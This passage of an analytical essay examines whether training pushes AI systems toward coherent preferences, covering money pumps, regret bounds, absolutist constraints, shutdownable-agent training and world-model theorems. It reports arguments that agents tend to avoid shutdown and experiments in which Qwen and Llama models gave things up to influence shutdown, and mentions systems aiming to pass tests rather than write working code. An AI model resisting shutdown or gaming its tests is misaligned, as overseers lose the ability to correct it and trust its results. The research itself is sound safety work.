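Now take a predictor that places the cities on a single scale of value. The usual formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model. As *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) sets it out, each option gets one number $\Omega$, and the probability of choosing A over B is $\Omega_A/(\Omega_A+\Omega_B)$. Let $x=\ln(\Omega_A/\Omega_B)$, $y=\ln(\Omega_B/\Omega_C)$ and $z=\ln(\Omega_C/\Omega_A)$. The three ratios multiply to 1, so $x+y+z=0$. The loss on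 the first question works out to $\ln(1+e^{-x})+x/3$, and the other two have the same form. When we add them up, the terms $x/3$, $y/3$ and $z/3$ cancel, leaving

$$\ln(1+e^{-x})+\ln(1+e^{-y})+\ln(1+e^{-z}).$$

Each term is convex and $x$, $y$ and $z$ must sum to zero, so the total is lowest when all three are zero. The best such predictor therefore gives the three cities the same value, assigns probability one half to each answer on every question, and has a loss of $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ per question.

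So the predictor with cyclic answers has the lower loss. The same holds under a weaker kind of consistency, which requires only that a predictor's most likely answers don't form this cycle. Such a predictor must give at least one majority answer a probability of one half or less. Its loss is then at least 0.693 on that question and at least 0.637 on each of the other two, so its average loss is at least 0.655. Once training brings the average loss below 0.655, the most likely answers must be cyclic.

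The same training would have reproduced a ranking if the majorities had formed one, so prediction does not always lead to cycles. The result also depends on which questions are in the data. Without the comparison between C and A, the Bradley–Terry predictor fits both remaining questions perfectly with values of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, and it gives C a one-in-five chance of beating A. Another network could have the same training loss and give C a two-in-three chance.

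Developers often fit a single scale when they train language models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. *DPO Unchained* (2025) describes a model of this kind, in which the probability of choosing an answer is its reward divided by the sum of both answers' rewards. Preferences based on these rewards can't be cyclic. But the formula the developers chose is what rules out cycles, and in the three-city example this makes the predictions worse.

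A predictor can lose money only if someone lets it make choices. Suppose developers connect the perfect predictor to an account and have it act on its most likely answer, and a one-cent fee per swap doesn't change the majorities. It will swap A for C, C for B and B for A, paying three cents a round. If it instead samples each answer with the predicted probability, it accepts two-thirds of offers on average. A trader who repeats each refused offer until the predictor accepts it then needs an average of four and a half offers per round and still collects three cents.

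Whether the sampling system has cyclic preferences depends on how often an agent must choose something to count as preferring it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), which is about learning people's preferences from their choices, assumes that people choose their preferred option more than half the time. By that standard, choosing an option two times in three is enough to count as preferring it, so the system's preferences are cyclic.

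The pump works only if the predictor answers each offer independently of the earlier ones. If its earlier answers are in its input, and its training data included texts in which one person answered several questions, it can infer the writer's likely ranking. Someone who chose C over A must rank the cities B, C, A or C, A, B. People with these two rankings split evenly between B and C, so the predictor might accept the second swap. But someone who then chose B over C must have the ranking B, C, A and would never give up B for A, so the predictor refuses the last swap. A perfect predictor of one person's answers is as consistent as that person, but if the answers were collected from separate people, its choices can be cyclic even though nobody's in the data are.

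### Average regret and rare situations

In reinforcement learning, the corresponding number is the average regret, the shortfall from the best possible policy. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of situation $s$ in training and $R(s)$ the system's regret there. If the average regret is at most $e$, then

$$p(s)R(s)\;\leq\;\sum_t p(t)R(t)\;\leq\; e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad R(s)\leq\frac{e}{p(s)}.$$

The first step holds because regret is never negative, so leaving out the other situations can only lower the sum.

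Suppose a trading system has an average regret of a tenth of a cent per episode. In a situation that occurs once in a million episodes, the bound allows a loss of $1,000. The loss can be that large only if the system has zero regret in every other situation, but the average alone can't rule it out. For a situation that occurs once in a billion episodes, the bound allows a loss of $1 million, a scale that Gustafsson's lengthened money pump can reach.

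Situations this rare may have no influence on training, because a run of a million episodes has a 37% chance of never including a given one-in-a-million situation. The situation may also become more common after training. If it then comes up once in a thousand episodes, it can raise the average loss per episode by as much as a dollar. An adversary who discovers it can present it every time.

Regret also measures only losses in reward. If losing a few cents doesn't lower the reward, a money pump that takes three cents a round adds nothing to the system's regret. The bound therefore limits exploitation only to the extent that losses according to the system's own preferences are also losses in reward. Theorems that assume low regret on every task in a large family avoid the problem of rare situations, because the assumption applies to each task regardless of its frequency.

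For a situation that never occurs in training, $p$ is zero and there is no bound. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) uses this lack of a bound in an argument about shutdown. Many reward functions are compatible with an agent's training, and they stay compatible if the rewards of states the agent never visited are swapped. Suppose one of these functions makes shutting down the best choice in some new situation, where the agent could instead keep operating in any of $n$ states. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for each of these states gives $n$ more compatible functions, all of which make avoiding shutdown the better choice. So avoiding shutdown is best under at least $n$ in every $n+1$ of the functions grouped this way, which is at least 90% when there are nine such states.

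This is a count of reward functions. To turn it into a prediction about agents, we have to assume that training is about equally likely to produce any of these functions, and that the agent pursues some reward function in states unlike any it has met. The second assumption is close to what the coherence argument is supposed to prove, so low regret in training can't establish it.

### What reward does to a policy

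A policy can earn almost all the available reward in training without the system valuing reward. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues for this from the way common training methods work. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest of them, the training procedure responds to an action $a$ in situation $s$ by changing the network's internal numbers $\theta$ as follows:

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta+\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s).$$

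Here $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the probability of the action, $R$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The reward multiplies the step, so it determines how much more likely the procedure makes that action in similar situations. The network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or represent it.

Turner gives the example of a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the trash going in the bin, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, it could press the button itself, but it has no particular reason to, because nothing has strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. Turner calls a system a *reward optimizer* only if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without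 reward, and does not expect training to usually produce such a system.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. Training also selects for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for seeking reward, the goal and red things. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm converges to a reward-maximizing policy, but Turner argues that their conditions are unrealistic for agents in the world, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

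The argument is about *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. A system that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward would be a reward optimizer by design. Turner also left open what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. This gap is large today because such a model has already been trained on a lot of text about reward, so reinforcement learning could strengthen a tendency to reason about how to obtain it.

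The coherence argument depends less on whether a system values reward than on whether it has any preferences over outcomes. Turner's trash robot may well have some, since its habits lead it toward a future in which the trash is in the bin. But we can't infer its utility function from its reward function, or assume that it has one. A cleaning robot might learn in training to clear glass before paper in kitchens, paper before metal in offices, and metal before glass in garages, because each order earned the most reward in that kind of room. Its policy is optimal in training. If no training room contained all three materials, its training loss doesn't rule out cyclic priorities in a storeroom that does.

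### Rewards that respond to more than outcomes

Developers can design a reward function to respond to more than outcomes. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes training AI systems to obey absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. For example, a painkiller might cure a patient's headache but have a 50% chance of killing the patient. An ordinary reward function rewards the patient's recovery and severely penalizes the patient's death. Barrington's reward function penalizes prescribing the drug even when it works, because the risk was too high.

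Nearly every real act carries a small risk of killing someone, so a ban on all such risk would forbid driving to the shops. Barrington therefore has the agent compute how badly it expects each act to violate its duties and round that number, so that very small expected violations become zero. Among acts with the same rounded number, the agent chooses the one with the highest expected value.

An agent that follows this rule violates independence. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a gun at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the next chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger would kill Amber, but not pulling it would lead to many other deaths, say 1,000. If the next chamber is empty, pulling the trigger would only frighten her. Not pulling the trigger therefore leads to ten expected deaths, and pulling it to 0.01. A 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, so Ronnie should pull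 the trigger. But if he knew the chamber was loaded, his duty not to kill would forbid it, and if he knew it was empty, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. He should refrain in either case if he knows which one he is in, but pull the trigger if he doesn't.

Suppose Ronnie could look into the chamber for free. If he looked, he would not pull the trigger whatever he saw. Without looking, he thinks pulling it is better, so he would pay not to look. Defenders of expected utility see such payments as a sign of irrationality. Barrington answers that a money pump shows that an agent ends up with a worse outcome than it could have had, but an absolutist agent also judges its acts by whether they violate a duty. It has not necessarily lost anything by its own standards.

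Barrington then addresses the prediction that capable systems will drop such constraints because keeping them would lose reward. That prediction depends on a reward function that responds only to the value of outcomes. Under the risk-sensitive reward function, the system would lose reward by breaking the constraint. Barrington also describes a two-part design. One part proposes acts that maximize reward, and the other, trained to recognize unacceptable risks, blocks some of them. The first part would learn not to propose acts that the second will block.

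This answers the claim that training must push a system toward maximizing expected value, but it does not show that a system trained this way will keep its constraints. Barrington infers what the system will learn from what would maximize its reward, and the $e/p$ bound applies to constraints as well as to profits. A system could respect a constraint almost always in training and break it in a rare situation. Barrington acknowledges that a simulation never captures everything about the real world, and offers constraints as protection against harmful behaviour that training misses as a result. But if the system learns the constraint in the same simulation, the constraint may fail in the same situations.

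### Training agents to have preferential gaps

Thornley and his collaborators have trained agents to have incomplete preferences, hoping to build agents that will not resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarizes an earlier theorem of Thornley's, which assumes, among other things, that an agent's preferences are complete and transitive and that it reasons backward. Under these assumptions, an agent that thinks it can do more good by staying on will choose to prevent shutdown. An agent with suitable preferential gaps lacks complete preferences, so this conclusion might not apply to it.

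*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) defines preference entirely by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when both are available, and it lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. This standard is much stricter than choosing X more than half the time. By this definition, the predictor that samples its answers about the three cities has no preferences among them, while the predictor that always gives its most likely answer has cyclic preferences.

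The agents moved around small grids and collected coins. In the main grid, a run ends after four steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach in a short run is worth 2, and the best in a long run is worth 3. An ordinary reward function pays the value of the coin, so the best policy is always to press the button. The researchers wanted the agent to have preferences between runs of the same length and no preference between runs of different lengths. Their reward for a coin of value $c$ in the $i$-th run of a series is

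$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

where $N$ is how many earlier runs in the series had the same length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, $m$ is the most that the agent could have collected in a run of that length, and $\lambda$ was 0.9.

Suppose the agent has chosen short runs ten times in a row. In the eleventh run, the exponent for a short run is $10-5=5$, which multiplies the reward by 0.59. For a long run it is $0-5=-5$, which multiplies the reward by 1.69. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that, over a series of two or more runs, every policy that maximizes this reward chooses the length at random, with equal probabilities, and then collects the best coin for that length. Perfectly optimizing a training reward can therefore produce behaviour that violates completeness by their definition.

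They trained ten agents with each reward function for 131,072 runs. They measured each agent's *neutrality* and *usefulness*. Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses the two lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

| Reward function | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
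| Penalizes repeated lengths | 0.995 | 0.900 |

A neutrality of 0.199 corresponds to pressing the button about 97% of the time. The agents with the new reward function learned to collect coins about as quickly as the others, but usefulness does not count the coins an agent gives up by choosing a short run. Ignoring the small discount for delay, a perfect agent collects an average of 2.5 per run under the new reward function and 3 under the ordinary one. The new policy therefore has a regret of half a point per run under the ordinary reward function and none under its own.

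Random choice between two lengths could also mean that the agent is indifferent between them. Unlike indifference, a preferential gap must persist when one option gets better. In one experiment, the researchers removed the division by $m$ and varied the value of one coin while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality remained above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10. However, they trained separate agents for each value, so this doesn't show that a single agent's gap persists as an option improves. A neutrality of 0.5 also allows an agent to choose one length 89% of the time, which many people would call a preference.

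In a follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids each and tested them on 200 others, none of which was a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of a training grid. Agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality and 0.74 and 0.75 on usefulness. They were 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with the ordinary reward function. Cullen and colleagues suspect that acting randomly kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely. They also fine-tuned a language model on written versions of the task, in which it chose among five courses of action. On new prompts, it scored 0.96 on neutrality and 1.0 on usefulness.

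These tests involve known consequences, but in the world an agent can usually affect only the chance of shutdown. Theoretical work by Thornley in 2025 addresses this. As Cullen and colleagues report, he proved that an agent with preferences only between runs of the same length, if it meets some further conditions, will choose lottery $X$ over lottery $Y$ whenever both give some chance to the same lengths and

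$$\sum_{l}u(X|l)>\sum_{l}u(Y|l),$$

where $u(X|l)$ is the expected utility of $X$ given that the run has length $l$. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear in the formula. Suppose that allowing shutdown gives the agent 2 coins in a short run and 6 in a long one, with a 90% chance of a short run. By paying one coin in either case, it could make a long run 90% likely. Its expected number of coins would rise from 2.4 to 4.6, so an agent that maximizes expected coins would pay. The agent in the theorem compares $2+6=8$ with $1+5=6$ and doesn't.

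A fuller account of the experiments in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes a test of this kind, in which Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. After training with the new reward function, Qwen's average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Influencing shutdown had been Qwen's most likely choice on 59% of prompts, and this share dropped to 1%. Llama's share dropped from 53% to about zero. These are large drops on a task the models weren't trained on, but an agent that fully met the theoretical condition would never give anything up to influence shutdown.

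It's also unclear whether these agents are safe from the money pump for completeness. In the Lisbon and Oslo example, an agent that decides each swap by coin toss and doesn't remember the first offer has a one-in-four chance of making both swaps and losing the extra $100 a year. Thornley and colleagues expect that training advanced agents would teach them not to pay to shift between options they have no preference between, because that is like agreeing to toss a coin and then paying to bias it. They describe their argument as somewhat speculative and plan to test language-model agents for this behaviour.

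### Rewarding verified results

Defenders of the coherence argument can grant that an unusual reward function leads to unusual preferences, but reply that the reward functions developers most want to use favour preferences about outcomes. Rewarding a model when its program passes its tests is an example of what Levine calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward depends on the result, and the model can reach it in any way that passes the tests.

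In the abstract, the coherence argument is empty because an agent that goes in circles can always count as coherent if it likes going in circles. Verified rewards close this loophole when delay reduces the reward. Suppose a correct result earns a reward of 1 and every step before it multiplies the reward by 0.95. A policy that goes through a needless three-step loop earns 86% of what it would have earned without the loop, so training makes the loop less likely. A limit on time or answer length has a similar effect. Verified rewards also fit the setting of Wentworth and Lorell's coherence theorem, in which only the final state has value.

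Longer tasks strengthen the reply. A system that spends hours on a software project makes thousands of choices that matter only through their effect on the finished program. If it acts out of habit, without regard to the result, it is unlikely to do well on many such projects. Turner's point that reward has many correlates doesn't weaken this argument much, because the correlates are often outcomes too. A system might come to aim at passing the tests rather than writing a working program, but either way it has a preference about outcomes.

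Some evidence suggests that rewarding results can produce consistency as a by-product. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on forecasting questions, rewarding it according to what happened. On a separate benchmark of logically related forecasts, the trained model left fewer opportunities for arbitrage, although the training did not target consistency. This is to be expected because the true probabilities of events obey the laws of probability, so forecasts that get closer to them also get closer to being consistent. Matching its target more closely did not make the three-city predictor more consistent, because the majorities it was copying were cyclic.

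Verified results provide less support for the claim that a system has a single utility function. If every episode consists of one task with a reward of 1 or 0, the system never has to choose between repairing a program and proving a theorem. It could score perfectly on both and still have a preferential gap between them, or have cyclic preferences among three projects that someone offers it together. Developers could change this by including episodes in which the system divides limited time among several tasks, so that the reward function sets a rate of exchange between them. The consistency would then extend as far as those episodes do, and the $e/p$ bound would apply to rare combinations. Verified results are also only one part of training. The stages that turn a model into an assistant, and the training that Levine describes for shaping a model's character, can reward much besides results.

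### Adding a coherence penalty

Experimenters have found inconsistent probabilities and cyclic preferences in language models, and developers could train against these directly. Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes measuring a model's inconsistency and using the measurement as a test or as an extra penalty in training. His simplest case uses Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities fits the laws of probability exactly when no *Dutch book* exists against it. A Dutch book is a combination of bets at those probabilities that loses money whatever happens.

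Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and a 50% probability to no rain. A bettor sells the model a ticket that pays 50 cents if it rains, for 30 cents, and a ticket that pays 50 cents if it doesn't, for 25 cents. The bettor collects 55 cents and pays out 50 in either case, for a certain profit of 5 cents. In general, let the model give probability $p(E_i)$ to event $E_i$, and let $b_i$ be the bettor's stake on that event, with a negative number for a bet against it. Andrews defines the penalty as the largest profit the bettor can guarantee:

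$$L(p)=\max_{b}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_i b_i\left(\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega)-p(E_i)\right),\qquad \sum_i|b_i|\leq 1.$$

Here $\omega$ is a way the world could turn out, and $\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega)$ is 1 if the event $E_i$ happens in that case and 0 if it doesn't. The condition on the right limits the total stake to one dollar. By the minimax theorem, we can make the stated probabilities consistent by shifting each by at most $L(p)$, and no smaller limit is enough. In the rain example, $L(p)=0.05$, so we can shift both probabilities by five percentage points, to 55% and 45%.

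Developers would generate events whose logical relations they know, ask the model for its probabilities, calculate $L(p)$, and train the model to reduce it. They don't need to know which events happen, so they can produce unlimited questions without human labels. Calculating $L(p)$ means solving a linear program, which takes time polynomial in the number of events and the number of possible combinations of outcomes. The number of combinations can grow quickly, since twenty unrelated yes-or-no events have more than a million.

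Driving the penalty to zero would make the model's beliefs about those events consistent, but not necessarily accurate. Probabilities of 90% for rain and 10% for no rain have a penalty of zero, even in a desert. Andrews stresses that a coherent model can have terrible beliefs and goals, and he proposes adding the penalty to other training signals. He also describes similar measures that test whether some utility function could explain a model's purchases at different prices or its choices under uncertainty.

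In forecasting, the penalty doesn't conflict with prediction loss because the true probabilities minimize both, but with preferences it can. For example, removing the cycle from the three-city predictor's most likely answers would raise its loss from 0.637 to at least 0.655. Andrews suggests assigning the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and testing for consistency only within that role. This would avoid penalizing a model for reproducing different people's views, but it would also let the model be inconsistent across roles.

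A training penalty is also an average. If it averages 0.0001 over the generated sets of questions, a set that comes up once in a thousand could have a penalty of 0.1, which lets a bettor win ten cents for every dollar staked. Andrews suggests having a second model propose new problems based on the first model's earlier mistakes. The first model would then train more often on the kinds of problems it handles badly, provided the second model can find them.

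## Theorems that start from low regret over many tasks

Several recent theorems show that an agent with low regret over a family of tasks, in some cases on every task however rare, must have knowledge of its environment. Like the coherence argument, they reach a conclusion about the agent's structure, but they assume only that the agent performs well, without axioms about its preferences.

### Goals and regret

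*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent in an environment with finitely many states. At every step, the agent sees the current state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. These probabilities never change. From any state, some sequence of actions can lead to any other.

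Someone gives the agent a goal. The simplest goals name some states or actions and specify whether these must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in sequence or join alternatives with "or". A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer. Either result counts as success, so the robot should attempt whichever is more likely to work.

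The assumption about competence is that, for every goal $g$ up to a certain depth,

$$P(\text{agent achieves } g)\;\geq\;(1-\delta)\,\max_\pi P(\pi \text{ achieves } g),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all policies. Here regret is a share of the best achievable success rate. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.05, the agent must achieve it at least 76% of the time. Richens and colleagues deliberately avoid rationality axioms, which they say current systems don't satisfy.

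### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

Suppose a robot can push a sticking door, which opens on 30% of pushes. An observer doesn't know this figure and never sees the robot push the door. The observer can only give the robot goals and look at the first thing it does. Each goal has two alternatives, for some number $k$:

- show a red light, then push the door ten times, with at most $k$ openings; or
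- show a green light, then push the door ten times, with more than $k$ openings.

The lights make the robot commit itself before the first push, but they don't affect the door. Once committed, the robot can always return to the door for another try, but every push that counts has the same 30% chance of opening it. The robot's best chance of success with either light is therefore a binomial probability.

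| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Better light | Regret from the other light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | Green | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Green | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Green | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Red | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Red | 0.82 |

As $k$ rises, a robot that always picks the better light changes its choice from green to red at 3. The observer divides 3 by the ten tries and gets 0.3. This works in general because the robot switches at the median number of openings, which is always within one of the average.

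A robot with some regret might switch at a different point, but only where the wrong light costs little. If $\delta$ is 0.05, every mistake in the table costs too much, so the robot must switch at 3. If $\delta$ is 0.4, it could already show red at 2, and the observer would estimate 0.2. For a transition with probability $p$ and a goal with $n$ tries, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

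$$|\hat p-p|\;\leq\;\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n(1-\delta)}}.$$

With 100 tries and a $\delta$ of 0.05, the estimate for the door is off by at most 0.047. The method also works for very poor agents. If the robot achieves each goal only a tenth as often as the best policy would, the estimate from 10,000 tries is still off by at most 0.015. With that many tries, one of the two alternatives is almost certain to fail unless $k$ is close to the median, and even a poor agent would exceed its regret limit by choosing that alternative.

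The observer can recover the whole table of transition probabilities by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state. The proof shows that the agent's choices contain this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Agents that choose at random or fail at some goals

The proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Many trained systems choose partly at random, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to them, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. A robot that picks its light by tossing a coin succeeds half the time whatever the value of $k$. Since no policy's success rate can exceed 1, the robot's regret on these goals is never more than one half, even though its choices reveal nothing about the door. Below the limit, randomness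 makes the estimate less precise. For the door with 100 tries and a $\delta$ of 0.05, Cifuentes's bound is 0.071, compared with 0.047 for an agent that doesn't randomize.

The requirement that the agent do well on every goal is harder to satisfy. An agent that does excellently on most goals but fails completely at one has a $\delta$ of 1, which makes the bound uninformative. This happened when Richens and colleagues trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every level of training, the agents failed completely at some goals. The researchers then queried the agents with simpler either-or goals, such as achieving a given number of successes in a row or a given number of failures in a row. Using goals of depth up to 50, the method still recovered the transition probabilities, with an average error that fell from 0.157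 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained.

For comparison, guessing zero for every transition would give an average error of 0.05, because the probabilities of the 20 possible next states sum to one. At that depth, only agents with at least 5,000 steps of experience led to a better estimate than this baseline. The agents had explicit models of the environment and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can extract a model from an agent that has one, even if the agent fails at some goals, but it doesn't test whether other kinds of training would produce a model.

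### Replacing the worst case with an average

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, limits only the average regret over a family of either-or goals and allows the agent to choose at random. The proof begins by asking how much a wrong choice costs. Let the better alternative succeed with probability $\tfrac12+m$ and the other with probability $\tfrac12-m$, and let $w$ be the probability that the agent picks the worse one. If the agent carries out whichever alternative it picks as well as possible, its regret is

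$$\delta=w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

For the door at $k=2$, $m$ is 0.117, so a robot that always picks the wrong light has a regret of 0.38, as in the table. A robot that picks the wrong light a quarter of the time has a regret of 0.095. When $m$ is close to zero, the agent can pick either alternative with almost no regret, so low regret doesn't constrain its choice.

The proof separates these near coin flips from the other goals by choosing a margin $\gamma$ between 0 and one half. Near the median there are some values of $k$ for which $m$ is less than $\gamma$, and the proof allows the agent to do anything there. For all other values, the cost of a wrong choice limits how often the agent can make one. Nayebi's first theorem combines the two. Let $\bar\delta$ be the average regret over all transitions and all values of $k$, each counted equally. Then the average error in the recovered probabilities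 is at most

$$\frac{t}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\bar\delta}{c}+O\!\left(\frac1n\right),\qquad t=\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}},\qquad c=\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

With a margin of 0.25, the better alternative succeeds at least 75% of the time on the goals that count, and a wrong choice gives up at least two-thirds of the achievable success rate. So $c$ is 2/3, and $t$ is the square root of 3. For 100 tries and an average regret of 0.05, the bound is

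$$\frac{1.732}{10}+\frac{0.05}{0.667}\approx 0.173+0.075\approx 0.25,$$

plus the term of order $1/n$, which the constants in the proof put at about 0.036.

Whether this is informative depends on the size of the environment. An average error of 0.28 rules out a good deal with two states, but with 20 states, guessing zero everywhere does better. More tries help only up to a point. As $n$ grows, the $t/\sqrt n$ term shrinks to zero but $\bar\delta/c$ stays, and since $c$ is less than 1, the bound never drops below the average regret. An agent with an average regret of 0.05 could be perfect on 19 transitions out of 20 and choose the wrong alternative every time on the twentieth, however many tries the goals involve. Some estimates of the transition probabilities can therefore remain entirely wrong under an average limit, whereas under a worst-case limit more tries eventually reveal every probability.

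With only one try the bound is useless, because $t$ is greater than 1 and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. No better proof could recover the probability from a single push, because the robot only has to predict whether the door will open. It shows green if it estimates that the door opens more than half the time, so it gives the same answer for a door that opens on 51% of pushes as for one that opens on 99%. We learn even less from goals that the agent must achieve at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all such goals even if its choices place no limit on any transition probability. For example, if all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, whatever those effects are.

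### Knowledge of the world without preferences

An expected-utility maximizer has probabilities and utilities, and these theorems supply something like the probabilities. This gives limited protection against sure losses. Under the worst-case bound with 100 tries and a $\delta$ of 0.05, each estimated probability is within about 0.051 of the true one. Since the true probabilities are consistent, a Dutch book against a robot that bet at the estimated ones could take at most about five cents per dollar staked. But the observer inferred the estimates from the robot's choices between goals, and the theorem doesn't require the robot to bet at the same odds.

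The theorems don't establish that an agent has utilities of its own, because its goals come from outside. The same robot must pursue "at most three openings" or "more than three openings", depending on which goal it is given. An agent could do both perfectly and still, when given no goal, choose Lisbon over Oslo, Oslo over Rome and Rome over Lisbon. Its regret over the family of goals would be zero because none of them concerns what it chooses without an assigned goal.

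Richens and colleagues compare their result with a representation theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage's theorem derives a utility function and beliefs from preferences that satisfy certain axioms, but the beliefs need not be related to the actual environment. One could assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts completely at random. Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that the agent's behaviour reflects the true probabilities, but doesn't determine its preferences. They also describe a variant in which the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model of the world. The same procedure then recovers that model, even if it is wrong, so the conclusion is about the agent's own beliefs. Someone else still chooses the goals in this variant.

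Rewarding an agent for a single objective doesn't change this. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, replace the family of goals, which they consider unnatural, with one reward function over states. They ask how much an observer who initially knows nothing about the environment learns from being told which policy is optimal. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ policies that always take the same action in the same state. Each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which one is optimal conveys $n\log_2 m$ bits. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, in an environment described by 1,900 independent probabilities. The optimal policy for a single objective thus reveals far less about the environment than optimal policies for a large family of goals. The figure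 is the same for every reward function that doesn't value all states equally.

### Tasks that would expose a money pump

An agent can have no regret on the either-or goals and still be money-pumped. The goals require the robot to return to the door eventually, without a deadline, so on the way it could swap A for C, C for B and B for A a hundred times, paying a cent for each swap. By assumption, the agent can also get from any state to any other, including from an empty account to a full one, so no loss is permanent. Low regret could rule out money pumps only if the agent's score on some tasks fell when it paid for something it could have kept for free.

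A more basic difficulty with designing such a score is that regret is measured against the best possible policy, but an agent with cyclic preferences has no best policy by its own standard. An agent with a preferential gap between Lisbon and Oslo has no number for how much better one is than the other. To measure regret on a choice among such options, designers therefore have to supply their own scale, such as a reward for each option. The goals in these theorems don't provide one, because the agent either achieves a goal or doesn't, and success by one route counts as much as success by another. Any scale the designers supply ranks all the options in a complete and transitive order, and an agent with low regret has approximately adopted that order. Its coherence came from the scale, so the designers would have to explain why a system trained in some other way should be coherent.

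Even with a scale, an agent with low regret on every pairwise choice can still make choices that form a cycle. Suppose the designers value three options at $100, $96 and $92, and the agent's regret is at most 5% on each pair. It could choose the $96 option over the $100 one, giving up 4%, and the $92 option over the $96 one, giving up 4.2%. If it also correctly chooses the $100 option over the $92 one, its choices form a cycle. To exclude large losses, the family of tasks would also have to include the decision trees that exploit each violation. With regret limited to 5% in each tree, an agent that could have kept $100 might still lose up to $5 in any one of them.

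A limit on average regret is weaker still. Suppose the system that ranks a hundred options in order, except that it chooses the hundredth over the first, faces one trading sequence for each of the 161,700 ways to pick three options. Its choices are cyclic only when the three include both the first and the hundredth, which happens in 98 cases. Even if it lost everything in those 98 and nothing in the rest, its average regret would be only 0.0006. A limit of 0.001 on average regret would therefore not show that the system has no cycles, even though the tasks cover every possible cycle of three options.

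Richens and colleagues, Cifuentes, Harwood and colleagues, and Nayebi do not prove that low regret on some family of tasks rules out money pumps. Nayebi stresses that a family of tasks can't force an agent to draw distinctions that the tasks don't test. Another of Nayebi's theorems concerns memory, which matters for money pumps. Suppose two histories look the same at present but call for opposite bets, each with at least a 75% chance of being right. An agent that ends up in the same internal state after both histories must bet the same way in both, so its regret averages at least a third across the two. An agent with low regret on such pairs must therefore remember which history occurred.

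The theorem doesn't show that an agent with a preferential gap must have the memory that Thornley's rule requires, because the theorem applies only where the two histories require opposite answers. An agent that holds the Oslo job should refuse the ordinary Lisbon job if it earlier turned down the better-paid Lisbon job, but otherwise it may accept or refuse. An agent that always refused would have no regret after either history and would need no memory.

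## Arguments that optimization will remove exploitable behaviour

None of these theorems shows that good performance implies coherence, so defenders of the coherence argument rely on informal reasoning about how capable systems come to exist. An exploitable system wastes resources by its own standard. The people who improve it have reason to remove that waste, and the procedures that improve it should tend to do so. If this continues, the system should end up with no exploitable preferences. This reasoning is convincing for waste that somebody notices and can easily prevent, but it is less clear how much other waste it covers.

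### Yudkowsky's thesis

On Arbital, Yudkowsky predicts that people will be unable to name in advance any large violation of coherence that a sufficiently optimized agent will commit. This is a more modest claim than that capable agents are coherent.

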